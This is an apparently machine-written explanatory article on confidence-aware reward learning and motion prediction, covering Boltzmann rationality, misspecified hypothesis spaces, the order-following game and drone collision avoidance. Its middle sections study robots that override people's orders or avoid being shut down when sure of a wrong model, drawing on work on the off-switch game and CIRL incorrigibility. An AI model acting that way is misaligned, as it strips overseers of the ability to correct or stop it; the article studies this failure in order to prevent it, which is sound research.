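# Detecting When a Robot's Model of Human Goals Is Wrong: Confidence-Aware Reward Learning and Motion Prediction

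## How a machine judges whether a person's behaviour makes sense

Reward learning is the branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from what they do. The machine learns a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person likes it, and then plans behaviour that scores well. Many robotics papers use a cost function instead, which is the same rule with the sign changed. Researchers infer the rule because it is hard to write by hand. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys the evidence they use, including demonstrations of a whole task, comparisons between two options, a person's push on the robot's moving arm, and a person's decision to switch the robot off. Closely related methods predict where a pedestrian will walk next by inferring a goal and assuming that the person heads for it.

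Nearly all of these methods assume that people act more or less sensibly on goals that the machine can represent. This assumption often fails. A household robot may have no measure of fragility, and a drone's model may not include the coffee spill that a pedestrian is stepping around. Since about 2018, researchers have developed methods to detect such failures during the interaction. These methods estimate how rational the person appears under the machine's model and treat apparent irrationality as a sign that the model is missing something.

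### Features, weights and hypotheses

Take a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a kitchen table, past a laptop. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give such a robot three features, meaning measurable aspects of behaviour that the score can depend on. One adds up the squared speeds along the path, one adds up the cup's distance from the table, and one adds a penalty whenever the cup comes within a set radius of the laptop. The cost of a path x is then a weighted sum:

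C(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

Here each Φ is the total of one feature along the path, and the weights θ are how much each feature matters to this person. The robot learns the reward by finding θ, and its hypothesis space is the set of all θ it can consider. The person may also want the cup kept away from her own body, but no term in the sum represents that wish, whatever the weights. The robot then has a missing feature, and its hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning that nothing in it describes the person well. Learned features do not remove the problem, since any model can fail to capture the motive behind some human action.

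In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to get a whole probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions, where a simpler method would return one best guess. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward from behaviour.) The robot starts with a prior, the probability P(θ) that it gives each hypothesis in advance, and updates it by Bayes' rule when the person does something:

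P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(choice | θ′) × P(θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis θ′ in the space, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

To compute P(choice | θ), the robot needs the set of options the person chose from. In a comparison, this set is clear because the person sees both options. In a demonstration, it includes every path she could have shown but didn't. Jeon and colleagues point out that the robot never observes this set and may get it wrong.

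### The Boltzmann model

The robot also needs a rule for how a person picks among the options. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which makes an option exponentially more probable as its reward rises:

P(choice | θ, β) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / Σ exp(β × reward of each option)

If the model uses costs instead of rewards, β takes a minus sign. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every option's reward cancels out. If two options differ in reward by 2, a person with β at 0.1 chooses the better one 55% of the time. With β at 1 she chooses it 88% of the time, and with β at 10 she chooses the worse one only about twice in a billion choices.

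At β = 0, every option is equally likely regardless of its reward, so the person's choice carries no information about the reward. As β goes to infinity, only the best options keep any probability. Jeon and colleagues show that in this limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the true reward must rank the chosen option at least as high as every alternative. This is a dangerous way to interpret people's behaviour because a single mistaken choice permanently rules out the true reward.

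The formula has several justifications. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person whose choices earn, on average, a reward within a margin ε of the best available. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, meaning that it makes the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a smaller β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also mentions a derivation from bounded rationality, in which finding the best option takes energy. It argues, however, that the formula is too simple, because people act for reasons, and inferring their values accurately requires a richer account of those reasons. The objection has force, but the formula remains the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learns the reward from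 people's comparisons of a model's outputs.

### Two readings of β

The older interpretation treats β as a trait of the person. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe it as a measure of how good an optimiser the human is. They expect it to differ between kinds of input, since demonstrating a task with an awkward interface is harder than pointing at the better of two videos. They also note that many earlier papers left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and that others used one convenient value for every kind of feedback.

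Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, kept the formula but interpreted β as "model confidence", a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's motion. They did so because the same model may predict one walker very well and another badly, or predict one walker well until she turns towards a place missing from the robot's model. Her rationality does not change when she turns. Bobu and colleagues extended the idea to reward learning and called β "situational confidence".

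β can be read as a trait of the person or as the fit between this person and the robot's hypothesis space in this situation. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives both interpretations and uses the same equations for each. However, the robot should respond differently depending on which is right. If β is a trait, the robot can measure it once and keep the value, and a low value is a reason to give the person's input less weight. Ghosal and colleagues measure it by asking people to give feedback towards a reward that the experimenters have fixed in advance. If β is the fit, the robot has to keep estimating it during the interaction, and a low value is a reason to slow down or ask a question. The estimate alone does not settle which reading is right in a given case, because carelessness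 and a missing feature both lower it.

### Why uncertainty about θ is not enough

Even a Bayesian robot needs this extra number. It keeps a distribution over θ, but that distribution may not spread out to reflect the uncertainty when the person's behaviour fits none of the hypotheses.

A robot that uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's goals can fail to detect that none of its hypotheses explains the person's behaviour. The rule divides by the overall probability of the observed choice, so only the ratios between the choice's probabilities under different hypotheses affect the update. If the choice were a million times less probable under every hypothesis, the posterior (the distribution after the update) would be the same. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a robot tries to identify the correct hypothesis without checking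 whether any of them is correct. In the paper's illustration, a woman pushes a robot arm away from herself. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table, which it does measure. So it learns to carry things closer to the table. This is unintended learning, a change to the weight of a known feature because of input that was about something else.

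More data does not help, and can make matters worse. Liang's textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has an example that amounts to tossing a coin. An observer is sure that the coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and thinks both equally likely. (The textbook leaves the percentage general.) The coin then lands heads twenty times in a row. The odds for the 60% coin are now 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one, and they rise with every further head. Yet the observer still expects about 40% of future tosses to be tails, because updating only shifts belief between the two hypotheses and never calls the pair into question.

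Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the posterior in such cases concentrates on the available hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the hypothesis's probability, averaged over what really happens. It is zero for a correct hypothesis and grows as the hypothesis gives less probability to events that do occur. In the textbook's second example, again in terms of a coin, heads come up two times in three, but the observer considers only the rates four in five and one in two. Their divergences are 0.021 and 0.025 (in base-10 logarithms), so four in five is slightly closer to the truth. After 1,200 tosses with exactly 800 heads, the odds in its favour are about 13,000 to one, even though it is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification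 in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

The theorems assume independent draws from a fixed source, which a person's successive pushes on a robot arm hardly are, so they do not apply exactly. But the theorems depend on a ratio of likelihoods that compounds with each observation, and the same compounding occurs in a robot that updates this way. Given enough input, the robot can become nearly certain of its least bad hypothesis.

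### Estimating θ and β together

The remedy is to treat β as unknown too. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) over every pairing of a hypothesis with a confidence level, and updates all of them at once:

b′(θ, β) = P(choice | θ, β) × b(θ, β) / Σ P(choice | θ′, β′) × b(θ′, β′)

Fisac and colleagues use this update, and Bobu and colleagues use it for rewards. The sum can be very large, so both groups restrict β to a short list of values. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, worked well.

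Pairs with a low β serve as a fallback when no θ explains the person's behaviour well. They predict nearly random behaviour whatever θ is, so they lose to a good explanation but beat a bad one. A pair with a high β puts almost all of its probability on a few options, so it becomes more probable when the person chooses one of them and much less probable when she doesn't. The same update automatically limits how much the robot learns about θ from behaviour it can't explain. At β = 0 the choice is equally probable under every θ, so if the robot puts all its belief on β = 0, the posterior over θ equals the prior and the robot has in effect ignored the input.

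Berk's theorem still holds for this larger space, so the posterior still goes to the least bad candidate. But that candidate can now be a pair that predicts hardly anything, which the robot can detect. Bobu and colleagues suggest raising a flag if the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. The robot might then stop and ask for clarification, or discard the input and carry on.

In the Boltzmann formula, β and θ appear only as a product, so doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. For example, costs of 0, 2 and 2 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as costs of 0, 4 and 4 with β = 0.5. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish someone who cares a great deal and chooses imprecisely from someone who cares half as much and chooses twice as precisely. Bobu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by allowing only weight vectors of length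 one, so that β alone sets the scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same problem, noting that the data do not determine β without a calibration reward, one whose values the researchers already know.

Even with θ at a fixed length, a value of β is meaningful only within its own task. If every feature is measured in centimetres instead of metres, all the costs grow a hundredfold and β shrinks to a hundredth of its value. A β threshold that works for one robot is therefore little help in choosing one for another.

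### Three routes for a cup

A small example shows the whole calculation. A robot can carry a cup along route A, B or C, and it considers two hypotheses about what the person wants. Their costs are:

| Hypothesis | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short path" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Avoid laptop" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot allows β to be 0.1, 1 or 10. With two hypotheses, this gives six pairs of hypothesis and confidence, and each starts with probability 1/6. Both hypotheses have costs on the same scale, which serves the same purpose as fixing the length of θ.

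Under either hypothesis one route costs 0 and two routes cost 2, so the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is always 1 + 2exp(−2β). The probability that the person picks a given route is therefore:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route that costs 0 | 0.3792 | 0.7870 | almost 1 |
| Either route that costs 2 | 0.3104 | 0.1065 | 0.000000002 |

Now the person chooses C, because it keeps the cup away from her body. The robot cannot represent that reason. C costs 2 under both hypotheses, so the bottom row of the table applies to both, and the choice gives no ground for preferring one to the other. They stay at 50% each. The belief about β does move:

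P(β = 0.1 | C) = 0.3104 / (0.3104 + 0.1065 + 0.000000002) = 0.74

If she chooses C three times, the robot multiplies the likelihoods, which here means cubing them:

P(β = 0.1 | C, C, C) = 0.0299 / (0.0299 + 0.0012) = 0.96

After three choices, the hypotheses about short paths and laptops are still at 50% each, but the robot has strong evidence that neither explains her choices. The lowest β on the list is the most probable under both hypotheses, so any threshold between 0.1 and 1 would raise the flag.

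The hypotheses are evenly split partly because the costs are symmetric. Suppose instead that C runs a little farther from the laptop than A does, and costs 1.5 under "avoid laptop". A robot with β fixed at 10 then gives her choice of C a probability of about 2 in a billion under "short path" and 3 in ten million under "avoid laptop". Either probability is low enough that it should discredit its hypothesis. But the second is exp(5), or about 148, times the first, so after a single choice this robot assigns 99% probability to "avoid laptop". The joint update on the same choice assigns only 54% to "avoid laptop", and 70% to β = 0.1.

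Go back to the original costs, and let the person choose A three times. Before normalising, the six pairs have these weights:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Short path" | 0.0545 | 0.4874 | 1.0000 | 1.5419 |
| "Avoid laptop" | 0.0299 | 0.0012 | almost 0 | 0.0311 |

Dividing by the total, 1.5730, gives "short path" a probability of 1.5419 / 1.5730, or 98%, and β = 10 a probability of 1.0000 / 1.5730, or 64%. So the extra parameter has not stopped the robot from learning when one of its hypotheses fits. However, confidence builds more slowly than it falls. Each choice of A favours β = 10 over β = 1 by a factor of only 1.27, because a fairly rational person would also have picked A most of the time. Each choice of C favours β = 0.1 over β = 1 by a factor of 2.9, and a single C nearly rules out β = 10.

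The calculation uses the routes but not her reasons for choosing them. If A had been the route that kept the cup farthest from her body, she would have chosen it three times for that reason, and the robot would have reached the same 98% and 64%, sure of a wish she never had. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, considers the method's greatest drawback to be that a wrong hypothesis may explain the input well enough. More input, and more varied input, makes this less likely because the same wrong hypothesis has to fit all of it. In the kitchen, the robot could watch her choose again after the laptop has been moved or when she is standing somewhere else.

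## A robot that decides whether to follow orders

In an early attempt to detect a wrong model, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) looked at how often a robot would do what it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* studies a robot that receives orders but may do something else. Some disobedience seems desirable. For example, a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

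### The order-following game

In each round the robot faces a new situation with several possible actions. The person orders one of them, but the robot chooses which one to carry out. They share the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, but only the person knows the weights θ. Her orders follow the Boltzmann model, so some of them are mistakes. The rounds are independent.

A blindly obedient robot carries out every order, while an inferring robot treats orders as evidence about θ and takes the action that scores best under its current estimate. Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience, the probability that it carries out an order, and its autonomy advantage, the average extra reward it earns compared with carrying out the order. A blindly obedient robot has zero autonomy advantage by definition, so a robot must sometimes disobey to earn more reward.

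### Why inference can beat obedience

Suppose a coffee robot can serve regular or decaf, and its owner prefers regular by 2 units of reward. With β at 1, she orders regular 88% of the time and decaf, by mistake, 12% of the time. After enough orders, the robot is confident that she prefers regular and serves it even when she asks for decaf. This yields 2 more units than obeying would on 12% of orders, an average gain of 0.24 per order.

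Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average by deciding for itself as by obeying every order, provided that it plans with the mean of its posterior over θ. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the mean weights. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is always among the candidates. They also show that a robot whose estimate converges on the true θ eventually gains the largest possible advantage over an obedient one. By then it obeys only optimal orders, so it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

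A robot can improve more on the choices of a less rational person, but it takes longer to learn what that person wants. With β at 0.1, the coffee drinker orders the wrong drink 45% of the time, and a robot that knew her taste would gain 0.90 per order. But each order for regular multiplies the odds that she prefers it by only 1.2, compared with 7.4 when β is 1. In the paper's simulations, the robot's advantage likewise ends up higher with a less rational person but takes longer to get there.

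### How the estimate affects obedience

The posterior mean combines the orders with the robot's prior, and a strong prior can lead the robot to reject the first order. The maximum likelihood estimate ignores the prior and uses the weights that make the observed orders most probable. After one order, those are weights under which that order was right, if any exist. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this estimate obeys the first order whenever any inferring robot would, which they describe as giving people the benefit of the doubt. They have to cap the length of the weight vector, since otherwise ever larger weights would keep making the order more probable.

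The exception is an order that no weights can make best, which the paper calls dominated. For example, the menu might also include weak coffee, and the robot's only feature might be caffeine, at 0 for decaf, 0.5 for weak and 2 for regular. Regular is best if the weight on caffeine is positive, and decaf is best if it is negative, so weak coffee is never better than both. After one order for weak coffee, the robot infers a mild dislike of caffeine and would serve decaf.

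Maximum likelihood also protects the robot from a wrong assumption about β, which is how rational the person is. Since only the product of β and θ matters, a wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the robot still ranks the actions the same way and makes the same choice. The posterior mean doesn't have this protection. If the robot assumes too high a β, it gives the orders too much weight relative to its prior, and if it assumes too low a β, it moves away from the prior too slowly. But the same invariance means that a maximum likelihood robot can't use a poorly fitting β as a warning that its features are wrong, so it needs another sign.

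### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when a robot measures too few or too many features, varying the number from 1 to 20 when the correct number is 10. Each run draws ten true weights from a standard normal distribution, and each round offers ten actions whose features come from the same distribution. The simulated person's β is 0.5, which the paper lists as 2 because it divides by its rationality parameter instead of multiplying. The robot estimates the weights by maximum likelihood.

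Extra features did little harm. The robot's advantage was still positive, and it converged to the maximum as the robot learned to give the irrelevant features no weight. The robot also obeyed more often than one with the correct ten features, which makes sense because extra weights give it more ways to explain an order as sensible. When features were missing, the robot obeyed too little and its advantage could be negative, meaning its owner would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

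Suppose that a quarter of the coffee drinker's orders come in the evening, when she prefers decaf by 2 units, and that the robot has no feature for the time of day. With β at 1, about 69% of her orders are for regular, so the robot concludes that she likes regular and always serves it. Compared with obeying every order, this gains 0.24 per order during the day but loses 1.76 per order in the evening, for an average loss of about 0.26 per order. The robot can't detect its mistake from the share of regular orders, because someone who always preferred regular but had a β of 0.4 would order it just as often.

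Hadfield-Menell (2021) returns to the order-following problem in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* and concludes that a robot with an incomplete model of preferences will, with positive probability, keep taking suboptimal actions indefinitely, even as a person gives it more orders.

### The burn-in test

The detection procedure uses the fact that a maximum likelihood robot should almost always obey a first order. For an initial burn-in period of B rounds, the robot carries out every order. After each one it also estimates θ from that order alone, as if it were the first it had ever received, and checks whether the best action under this estimate is the one the person ordered. Its sample obedience is the share of burn-in orders that pass:

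sample obedience = (orders that match the robot's own choice) / B

If dominated orders are rare under a correct model, the sample obedience should be close to 1. The designer picks a small tolerance ε. If the sample obedience is below 1 − ε, the robot concludes that its model is probably missing features and obeys every order from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on its estimate from all the orders so far.

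In the simulations, with a burn-in of ten orders, this robot earned more than the untested one when features were missing and did as well when none were missing. The burn-in doesn't reduce its long-run performance because it lasts a fixed number of rounds.

However, the simulations are a favourable setting for the test. The test detects only dominated orders, and whether an order can be dominated depends on the number of actions and features. Each action can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its features, and it can be best under some weights only if that point is a corner of the shape that all the points span. Ten random points are all corners in either ten or nine dimensions. A robot with the correct ten features therefore always passes, however noisy the person is, but so does a robot missing one feature. The improvement in the simulations must have come from robots missing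 more than one. At the other extreme, a robot with a single feature can favour only the actions with the highest and lowest values of it, so most orders fail.

With few features and many actions, the test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about caffeine, she values it at 1 per unit, and β is 1. She then orders weak coffee by mistake about 16% of the time. She has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in ten orders, and for any ε below 0.1, one such order is enough to fail the test. The robot would then defer to her permanently because of an ordinary mistake. The test also doesn't flag the evening decaf, because with only two drinks on the menu, either order is best under some weight.

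After a false alarm, the robot loses only the extra reward it might have earned by disobeying, while a missed detection can leave it overruling a person who is right. This difference supports the recommendation in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that designers err on the side of obedience for now, by giving the robot too many features rather than too few and by using estimates that tolerate a wrong model. In the long term, Milli and colleagues want robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders.

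### When the robot is sure of a wrong model

The danger is greatest when the order is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1, and the person decides wrongly 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.60 on average, and waiting is worth 0.70 because she would probably stop a bad plan. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.89. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports that a robot has less incentive to let the person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows her to be irrational.

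A robot that updates within a misspecified hypothesis space can become 99% certain of a wrong hypothesis, and it then has the same reason to overrule her as if the hypothesis were right. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay he wrote with Freedman, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

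Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example of such a case. (Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a game in which a robot helps a person whose reward it has to infer.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action whose value depends on θ and is equally likely to be 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot compute the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action under either value of θ, so no order can change its choice. The error coincides with the bad θ in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. This loss is larger than the most the person can gain in the other cases, so the game has a negative expected value whatever she orders.

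Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the order, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9, but the losses return if the robot finds a way to avoid situations where she can give it. Milli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover these cases because it assumes the robot's posterior over θ is correct.

Their burn-in test would catch this error if the robot first faced a series of such choices. When the risky action is bad, the person orders the safe one, which the faulty robot can't explain under any θ. But Carey describes another robot that would pass. It mistakes two actions for one, and whenever it chooses that action itself, it performs the worse version. The person keeps ordering the better version, but the robot can't tell the two apart, so it predicts her orders perfectly. After the burn-in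 it performs the worse version indefinitely, so if the better version is shutting down, it will never shut down.

Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the whole model being right. He proposes a small, separate module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that watches for the shutdown command and overrides everything else. The rest of the system would need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even when its reward function or prior is wrong. This is hard to arrange because a robot that gets a large reward for shutting down will do so even when nothing is wrong. But if the reward exactly equals what the robot would get by carrying on, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button will lead the robot to avoid it.

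A robot can overrule a person even when its hypothesis space contains her true goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) considers a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives that shape only a 20% chance. She places her block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would also have done this half the time, so the robot's belief in her shape rises only to 33%, and it puts its block on top. If she had placed her block on top, she would have ruined the shape she wanted. Whenever the robot's initial belief in her shape is below a third, she has no move that gets her what she wants. A confidence estimate would not help, because her move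 is entirely rational under the wrong goal.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. The robot infers that someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there first, to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. They prove that this works whatever the robot initially believes, in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Milli and Dragan, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had proved that it is safer to read people literally when the robot doesn't know whether they are trying to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control over the outcome whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block example, that control depends on the person knowing the convention. Someone who wants one block on top but starts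 at the side without thinking about the robot now gets the wrong shape.

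## A drone flying around a walking person

The burn-in test checks a robot's model once, on the robot's first few orders. A robot that shares a room with a pedestrian has to keep checking, because a model that predicts her well for ten steps can fail on the eleventh. Fisac and colleagues built a continuous check in 2018 for a small four-rotor drone. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019; in print 2020), extended the safety analysis.

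In the running example, the drone crosses a room 3.66 m square and 2 m high while a person walks through it. The drone flies at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction, and the person walks at about 1 m/s or stands still. The drone collides with her if it enters a 0.3 m wide square centred on her, at any height, so it can't avoid her by flying over her head. The model assumes that she ignores the drone, so only the drone acts to avoid a collision.

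### The cost of a detour

To predict her next step with the Boltzmann model, the drone needs a reward for every step she could take. Fisac and colleagues use the distance she has to walk. If she is at x, takes the step u and wants to reach the goal g, the value of the step is

Q(x, u; g) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

The double bars stand for length. The first term is the length of the step, and the second is the straight-line distance that remains after it. A step straight toward the goal shortens the remaining distance by its own length, so the total stays the same. Any other step makes the total longer, and the extra length is her detour. A pause adds no distance, so under this formula stopping to read her phone looks as sensible as walking straight toward the goal.

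Suppose that her goal is far away down a long hall, and that she chooses among four steps, each 1 m long. (This leaves pauses aside.) A step towards the goal wastes nothing, a step to either side wastes about 1 m, and a step back wastes 2 m. The Boltzmann formula then gives these probabilities:

| Step | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0.263 | 0.534 | 0.9999 |
| Left | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.00005 |
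| Right | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.00005 |
| Back | 0.238 | 0.072 | 0.000000002 |

At β = 10, a step that adds a one-metre detour is about 22,000 times less probable than a direct step, while at β = 0.05 the goal has little effect on the probabilities.

### Letting old evidence fade

The drone measures where the person is, works out which step she took, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about β. It must do this many times a second, so Fisac and colleagues limit the list of β values to about ten.

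Plain Bayesian updating can react too slowly when the walker's behaviour changes. Suppose β is either 0.05 or 10, and each value starts at 50%. Every step towards the goal favours β = 10 by a factor of 3.8, so after ten such steps the odds are about 640,000 to one. Then a bee comes into the room, as in an example on the website of Sylvia Herbert, a co-author of the 2018 paper, and the walker steps sideways. That step favours β = 0.05 by a factor of about 5,500, but the odds are still 116 to one in favour of β = 10. The drone therefore remains 99% confident that its model describes her, even though the model has just failed.

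Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a hidden state in a hidden Markov model, meaning a quantity that the drone can't observe directly and that may change between observations. After each update, a smoothing step moves the probabilities of the different β values slightly closer together. Repeated many times, this gives older observations less and less weight. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, write a version of it as a formula:

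belief before the next update = (1 − ε) × belief after the last update + ε × initial belief

With ε at 5%, the probability of β = 0.05 can't fall below 2.5% before an update, however long she has walked straight. In the example it settles at about 3.4%. A single sideways step now raises it to 99.5%. If she then takes three steps towards the goal, the probability of β = 10 rises to 68%.

The drawback of smoothing is that the drone never becomes fully confident, even about someone who behaves exactly as the model predicts. If ε is too small, the drone reacts late, and if it is too large, the drone discards evidence it could have used.

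### From β to a map

The drone must also predict where she may be several seconds from now. It starts with all the probability on her present position and divides it among her possible steps according to the Boltzmann formula. It then does the same from each position she could have reached. Where two paths lead to the same place, it adds their probabilities. Each round gives a map of where she may be one time step later. The drone weights the predictions for the different values of β by the probability it currently assigns to each value.

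In the hall, three steps can take her to 16 different places. The value of β determines how the probability spreads over them:

| | Most likely place | Its probability | Places with a probability of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 3 m ahead | 99.97% | 1 |
| β = 1 | 1 m ahead | 18.6% | 9 |
| β = 0.05 | 1 m ahead | 14.8% | 16 |

If the drone avoids every place where she has at least a 1% chance of being, it avoids one place when β is 10 and all 16 when β is 0.05. A low β thus makes the drone keep away from her without a separate rule for caution. When she behaves as predicted again, her predicted positions cover a smaller area and the drone can take a shorter path.

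Nakamura and Bansal widen predictions in the same way without the Boltzmann formula, using a neural network that predicts how a human driver will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a bell curve for each control, and they divide the curve's variance by β, which can be at most 1. A β of 0.25 doubles the curve's width. In one of their simulated scenarios, a driver makes a U-turn that the network doesn't predict. The self-driving car recognises the possible collision two seconds earlier with the confidence estimate than without it, in time to stop before the stop line.

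A drone could do without the model by staying out of everywhere she could physically reach. If she walks at 1 m/s, that area is a disc 2 m across after one second and 6 m across after three, which is wider than the room. Bajcsy (2019), in a workshop talk also called *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, presents the confidence estimate as a way to decide which part of this disc to avoid.

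But a low β is a poor substitute for the whole disc. It describes a person who picks nearly every step at random, and random steps mostly cancel out, unlike those of a person walking steadily towards a goal missing from the drone's model. At β = 0.05, each sideways step in the hall has a probability of 25%, but the probability of ten in a row is about one in a million. The drone's map for ten seconds ahead therefore shows the place she is heading for as practically empty.

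*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) proposes a predictor that avoids this problem. It uses a cutoff to sort her possible actions at each moment into likely and unlikely ones, then finds every place she could reach by likely actions alone, without multiplying their probabilities. With a cutoff of 10%, ten sideways steps at β = 0.05 would all count as likely, so the place ten metres to the side would stay on the map. At β = 10, only the steps towards the goal would count. Bansal and colleagues designed the method for cases in which the robot's initial beliefs or its model of her choices are wrong, because a robot that relies on exact probabilities may then confidently plan unsafe motions.

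### More than one goal

The example so far assumes that she has one known destination. To handle several usual destinations, Fisac and colleagues use the joint update over θ and β, with θ standing for the goal. The map then narrows to a single path while she walks towards one of the known goals, and widens when she heads somewhere else.

With β fixed at 10, the drone can settle on whichever goal fits her movement least badly, just as the robot with the cup settled on "avoid laptop". Suppose its model has two goals, one far ahead of her and one far to her left, and she turns round and walks back. Her first step back wastes 2 m if she is heading for the goal ahead but only 1 m if she is heading for the one on the left. The drone therefore assigns a 99.995% probability to the left goal and avoids the wrong part of the room. The joint update gives the two goals nearly equal probabilities.

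The joint update is practical only when θ has a short list of possible values. For quantities that vary continuously, Fisac and colleagues keep a single running estimate and update β as if it were correct. For example, the drone estimates the walker's speed by averaging her recent measured speeds. The researchers also suggest re-estimating such quantities only when β falls, which saves computation while the model still fits.

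### How far the drone strays from its plan

A good prediction of where the person will go is of little use if the drone strays from its planned path. The planner uses a simplified model in which the drone can change its velocity instantly, but a real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and wind pushes it off course. Planners often add a safety margin by rule of thumb, but such a margin doesn't guarantee safety.

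*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes the margin instead. It sets up a pursuit game between the simplified drone and a realistic model of the real one. The realistic drone steers to stay close, while the simplified drone steers to get away and the wind, up to a set strength, blows in the worst possible direction. The tracking-error bound is the largest distance that can open between the two drones when all the players act optimally. The real error is normally smaller, because an actual planner isn't trying to escape and the wind is seldom that unfavorable.

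Solving the game is slow, but the solution depends only on the position and motion of one drone relative to the other, so Herbert and colleagues can compute it in advance, without knowing the room or the route. The solution also gives a table of the best control for every relative state. In flight, the drone can use any controller while it is well within the bound, and it has to use the table only at the edge. In their example, which uses a different quadcopter model from the one in the pedestrian study, the plan moves at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and the wind adds up to 0.1 m/s. The resulting bound is 0.81 m in each direction.

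Some pairs of models have no such bound. If the real vehicle can't keep up with its plan, the gap grows without limit. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the same work, handles this case with a bound that increases over time by a known amount. Usually the designer can avoid the problem by choosing a slower planning model.

The 2017 version handled only stationary obstacles. Its planner enlarges every obstacle by the bound and then finds a path between them. A walking person's future position is uncertain, so Fisac and colleagues had to combine the bound with the probability map.

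### The 1% rule

For each point on a possible path, the drone considers every position it might be in, given the tracking error, and marks out where the person would have to be for a collision. In the example, this area is a rectangle around the planned point, with sides equal to the 0.3 m of the collision square plus the width of the tracking-error box. If the box were 0.4 m wide, the rectangle would be 0.7 m by 0.7 m. The drone adds up the probability that the person is inside the rectangle at that moment. If the sum is above 1%, it rejects the point and every path that runs through it.

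Designers or operators choose the threshold. Fisac and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between safety and the robot's ability to complete its task, because no path has zero risk when the map gives the person some probability of being in most of the room.

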